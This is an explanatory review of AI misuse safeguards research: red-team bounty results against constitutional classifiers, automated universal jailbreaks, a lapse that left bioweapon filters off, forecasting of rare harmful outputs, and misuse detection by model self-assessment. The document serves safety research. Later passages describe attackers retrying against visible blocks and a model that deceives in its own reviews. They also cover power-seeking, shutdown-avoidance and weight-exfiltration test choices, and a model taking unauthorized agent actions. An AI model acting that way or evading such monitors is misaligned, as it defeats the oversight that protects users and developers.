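Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this depends on a strict definition. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the term more loosely, as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. An attack that answers at least six of eight would seem to qualify.

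The final system also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The following calculations are not from the paper. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Finding one in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the previous generation's rate of 0.0187. At that older rate, red teamers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

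The evidence is better for the three newer systems taken together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, and chance alone would produce such a difference about 4.5% of the time. This gives some support to the idea that reading input and output together helps, but it doesn't establish that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The uncertainty is also larger than these figures suggest, because queries are not independent. One skilled participant may send thousands and find several vulnerabilities.

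The tests also differed in ways the counts do not reflect. The four systems guarded three models, although the researchers argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and the final system, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practice on. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. But the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have led participants to abandon or not report some attacks that would have counted as high-risk.

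Bounty participants are not the strongest possible attackers. Expert red teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system.

### Division of labor

Cunningham and Wei are joint first authors of the 2026 paper. On the probes, Cunningham led the evaluation and methodology, while Andrew Persic led the infrastructure and Jordan Abderrachid contributed to both. Wei, one of the project's supervisors, led the exchange classifier and cascade work, with substantial help from Zihan Wang and Peng. Logan Howard and Giulio Zhou red-teamed the classifiers.

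Mu, Tong and Jones did not co-write Constitutional Classifiers++. Jones commented on a draft of the 2025 probe study, which Peng and Wei co-wrote and Perez helped plan early on.

### Tests and failures since January 2026

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the result and responded with new countermeasures. The institute does not specify which generation of the classifiers it attacked, so the result is not direct evidence about the system with the probe.

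Anthropic has since built an automated attacker of its own. In an October 19 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared this system with participants in its bug bounties between April and September 2026. Both attacked three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers with the same eight questions. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

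Anthropic has not published the scores, so readers cannot tell how much harmful detail either side obtained. But the comparison suggests that human bounty programs, including those behind the 2026 paper, can miss attacks that a better search would find. The update does not name the researchers who built the system, so there is no basis for crediting it to any of the six.

Anthropic continued to train classifiers from constitutions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution for one of its newer models to define harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier blocks far fewer harmless biology questions.

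In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more basic failure. Its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from the launch of these safeguards in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody could discover misuse without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors and had not screened many of them adequately.

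Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are similar undetected problems. The company corrected its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

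Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had warned about this type of failure while the gap was still open. In an appendix on lessons from deployment, they write that software bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks, and that even a perfect classifier is useless if misconfigured. They recommend testing the system end to end. Paid red teaming like theirs would not have exposed the contractor gap, because the participants attacked systems with the classifiers switched on.

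## Forecasting rare behaviors and monitoring for misuse

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, and the model may then answer billions. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test, but it will occur about a thousand times in every billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), joint first authors Jones and Tong, with Mu, Leike, Perez, Sharma and others, proposed a way to estimate such risks from the small test.

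### Elicitation probability

Language models sample their answers, so the same query may get ninety-nine refusals and one harmful answer. A test that samples one answer per query will usually record a refusal and miss the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that a sampled answer shows the behavior.

Language models often have a low but nonzero probability of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

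Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a set of n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest p in the set. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, if 10,000 independent queries each had a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response would be about 63%.

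### How the forecast works

All of these forecasts need the upper tail of the distribution of p, including values too rare to turn up in the test. The researchers first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. The score can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, and every score converts back into a valid probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the extreme tail, the logarithm of this share falls roughly linearly as the score rises:

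log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

This relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs is the Gumbel distribution, for which

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

When ψ is large, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε, log S(ψ) is close to −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

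The researchers justify using the Gumbel distribution by analogy. The logarithm of a language model's loss falls predictably as the logarithm of its training compute rises, and trying more queries resembles using more compute on a search. This analogy gives a reason to expect the pattern but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

To make a forecast, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), is the point where S equals 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

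−log n = a · Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's last step has log n − b, which appears to be a mistake because it does not follow from the previous line. Converting the score back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))), so −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

In an invented example, the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Extending this pattern gives the last two rows of the table.

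| Number of queries | −log p | p that one query in this many exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

The example also confirms that the printed sign is wrong. As printed, the formula would give about 0.97 for 100 queries, but the measured value is 0.001.

### How accurate the forecasts were

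For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer to each question, and the researchers discarded any that already contained the answer's key term. They then used at most 1,000 test queries to forecast worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries and aggregate risk for up to 500,000.

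Sampling enough answers to estimate a tiny p takes a lot of compute. In most experiments, the researchers instead used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of the key term within that sentence.

They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

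| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a forecast meant to inform a release decision. Still, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

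The advantage was largest for behavior frequency. The baseline even got worse with more data, its error rising from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Most of the added queries are ordinary, and a curve that fits them well can still be wrong about the tail.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of misuse, since a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looking for the key term anywhere in the answer. The tail often followed the expected line here too, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest p would exceed 0.5. Finding a key term does not show that the instructions would work.

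The multiple-choice tests involved no attacker. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model chose between two actions, one of which was to seek power, avoid shutdown, or move the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The forecasts were less impressive in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the model favor the bad action. In those cases, the average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The researchers also caution that a model's choices on such questions might not match its behavior in open-ended use.

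Forecasts could also help red teamers decide how to spend a fixed budget. One test compared generating many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku to generating fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

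### Limits of the forecasts

A forecast from ten queries depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. In the invented example above, changing the second measured value from 0.01 to 0.007 would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.13 to 0.08, and changing it to 0.015 would raise it to 0.21. The method gives no margin of error for its forecasts.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries. They expect the linear trend to continue beyond that range, but a real deployment could require extrapolating much further than they tested.

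The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as test queries, but people may start using a model for new purposes, and attackers change their queries after seeing what fails. This is a serious limitation for the classifiers in the earlier sections, since the most damaging attacks came from people who adapted.

Jones's earlier auditing algorithm searches directly for a bad behavior, so it does not need a representative sample. But it can find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing evidence from both forecasts and direct searches. They also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when developers can use real queries and check whether the tail still follows the line.

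### Rare-event research in 2026

The most direct successor tackles the cost of estimating p. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events, and Angell and colleagues made it work for harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample k answers from it. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

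estimated p = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and U(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would. An answer that the alteration made 100 times more likely counts one hundredth as much. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 0.0001. The method requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

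Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst-case risk on queries they had not measured. Their predictions were accurate, but the unmeasured set was little more than twice the size of the measured one, a far shorter extrapolation than in the 2025 paper. They also had a language model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. Rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude, so a low p for one wording is weak evidence that a question is safe, and a test set with too few wordings may miss the riskiest ones.

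*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability of rare, extreme behavior instead of extrapolating to it. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the share that produces the most extreme behavior, generates more prompts like those, and repeats the process. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of the final, most extreme group. For instance, if each round kept the top tenth, three rounds would reach behavior with a probability of one in a thousand. The method needs only the model's answers and can work with as few as 200.

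Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, rather than misuse. They built their prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, so the prompts need not resemble anything people would type. They presented the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often such answers will occur in use.

Other researchers estimate narrower events more precisely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measures how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, and describes this as complementary to forecasting at deployment scale. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt methods from statistical physics and describe the field as "still in its infancy".

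### Self-assessment

Even when a developer forecasts misuse, someone still has to find it after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), a post on Anthropic's Safeguards Blog, describes a new method in which Claude reviews each conversation right after answering. Of the six researchers, only Jones, the last author, co-wrote it. The system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached that assessment.

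At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones at the same rate.

The method takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. While answering, a language model stores its intermediate computations in a KV cache. Claude can reuse them for the assessment, so it has to process only the instruction and write a few more tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which use linear probes, add about as little computation but look only for CBRN content, while self-assessment covers many kinds of misuse.

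According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from these assessments, not from the harmful requests or the answers to them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format and for matching Mythos Preview on points such as the type of harm and its priority.

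Larger models did much better, with the smallest of four sizes catching about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. This suggests that Claude was applying a general understanding of harm, which would help with kinds of misuse that have no classifier yet.

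Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 describes one business customer whose traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment helped expose a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate scams.

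### Can a model judge its own conversations?

The 78% measures agreement with another model, not the share of all misuse that Claude catches. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model and may share its blind spots. If the reference classifier shares them too, misuse that it and Claude both overlook will not lower the score.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, self-assessment would flag about 78 of them and 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of the flags would be wrong. Anthropic therefore groups flags by customer every day and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team, rather than acting on single flags, as 凤凰网 reports. Successful jailbreaks found this way could also supply examples for rapid response.

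Claude's self-assessment may also lack independence. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that if a jailbreak succeeds, the same model then has to review the exchange with the attacker's text still in its context. A separate classifier may understand the conversation less well, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed, rule-based controls that the model's arguments cannot affect.

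A result reported by 凤凰网 partly supports this objection. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered the block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, where users don't get this feedback. That makes trial and error harder, but an attacker who knows about the method could still try to influence the assessment without seeing the result.

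Self-assessment is least reliable as a check on Claude itself, because a model that deceives people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. In self-assessments, Claude has already reported cases where it took actions as an agent that the user had not authorized. This shows that Claude can report some of its own misbehavior, but it is not evidence about a model that is trying to hide its misbehavior.
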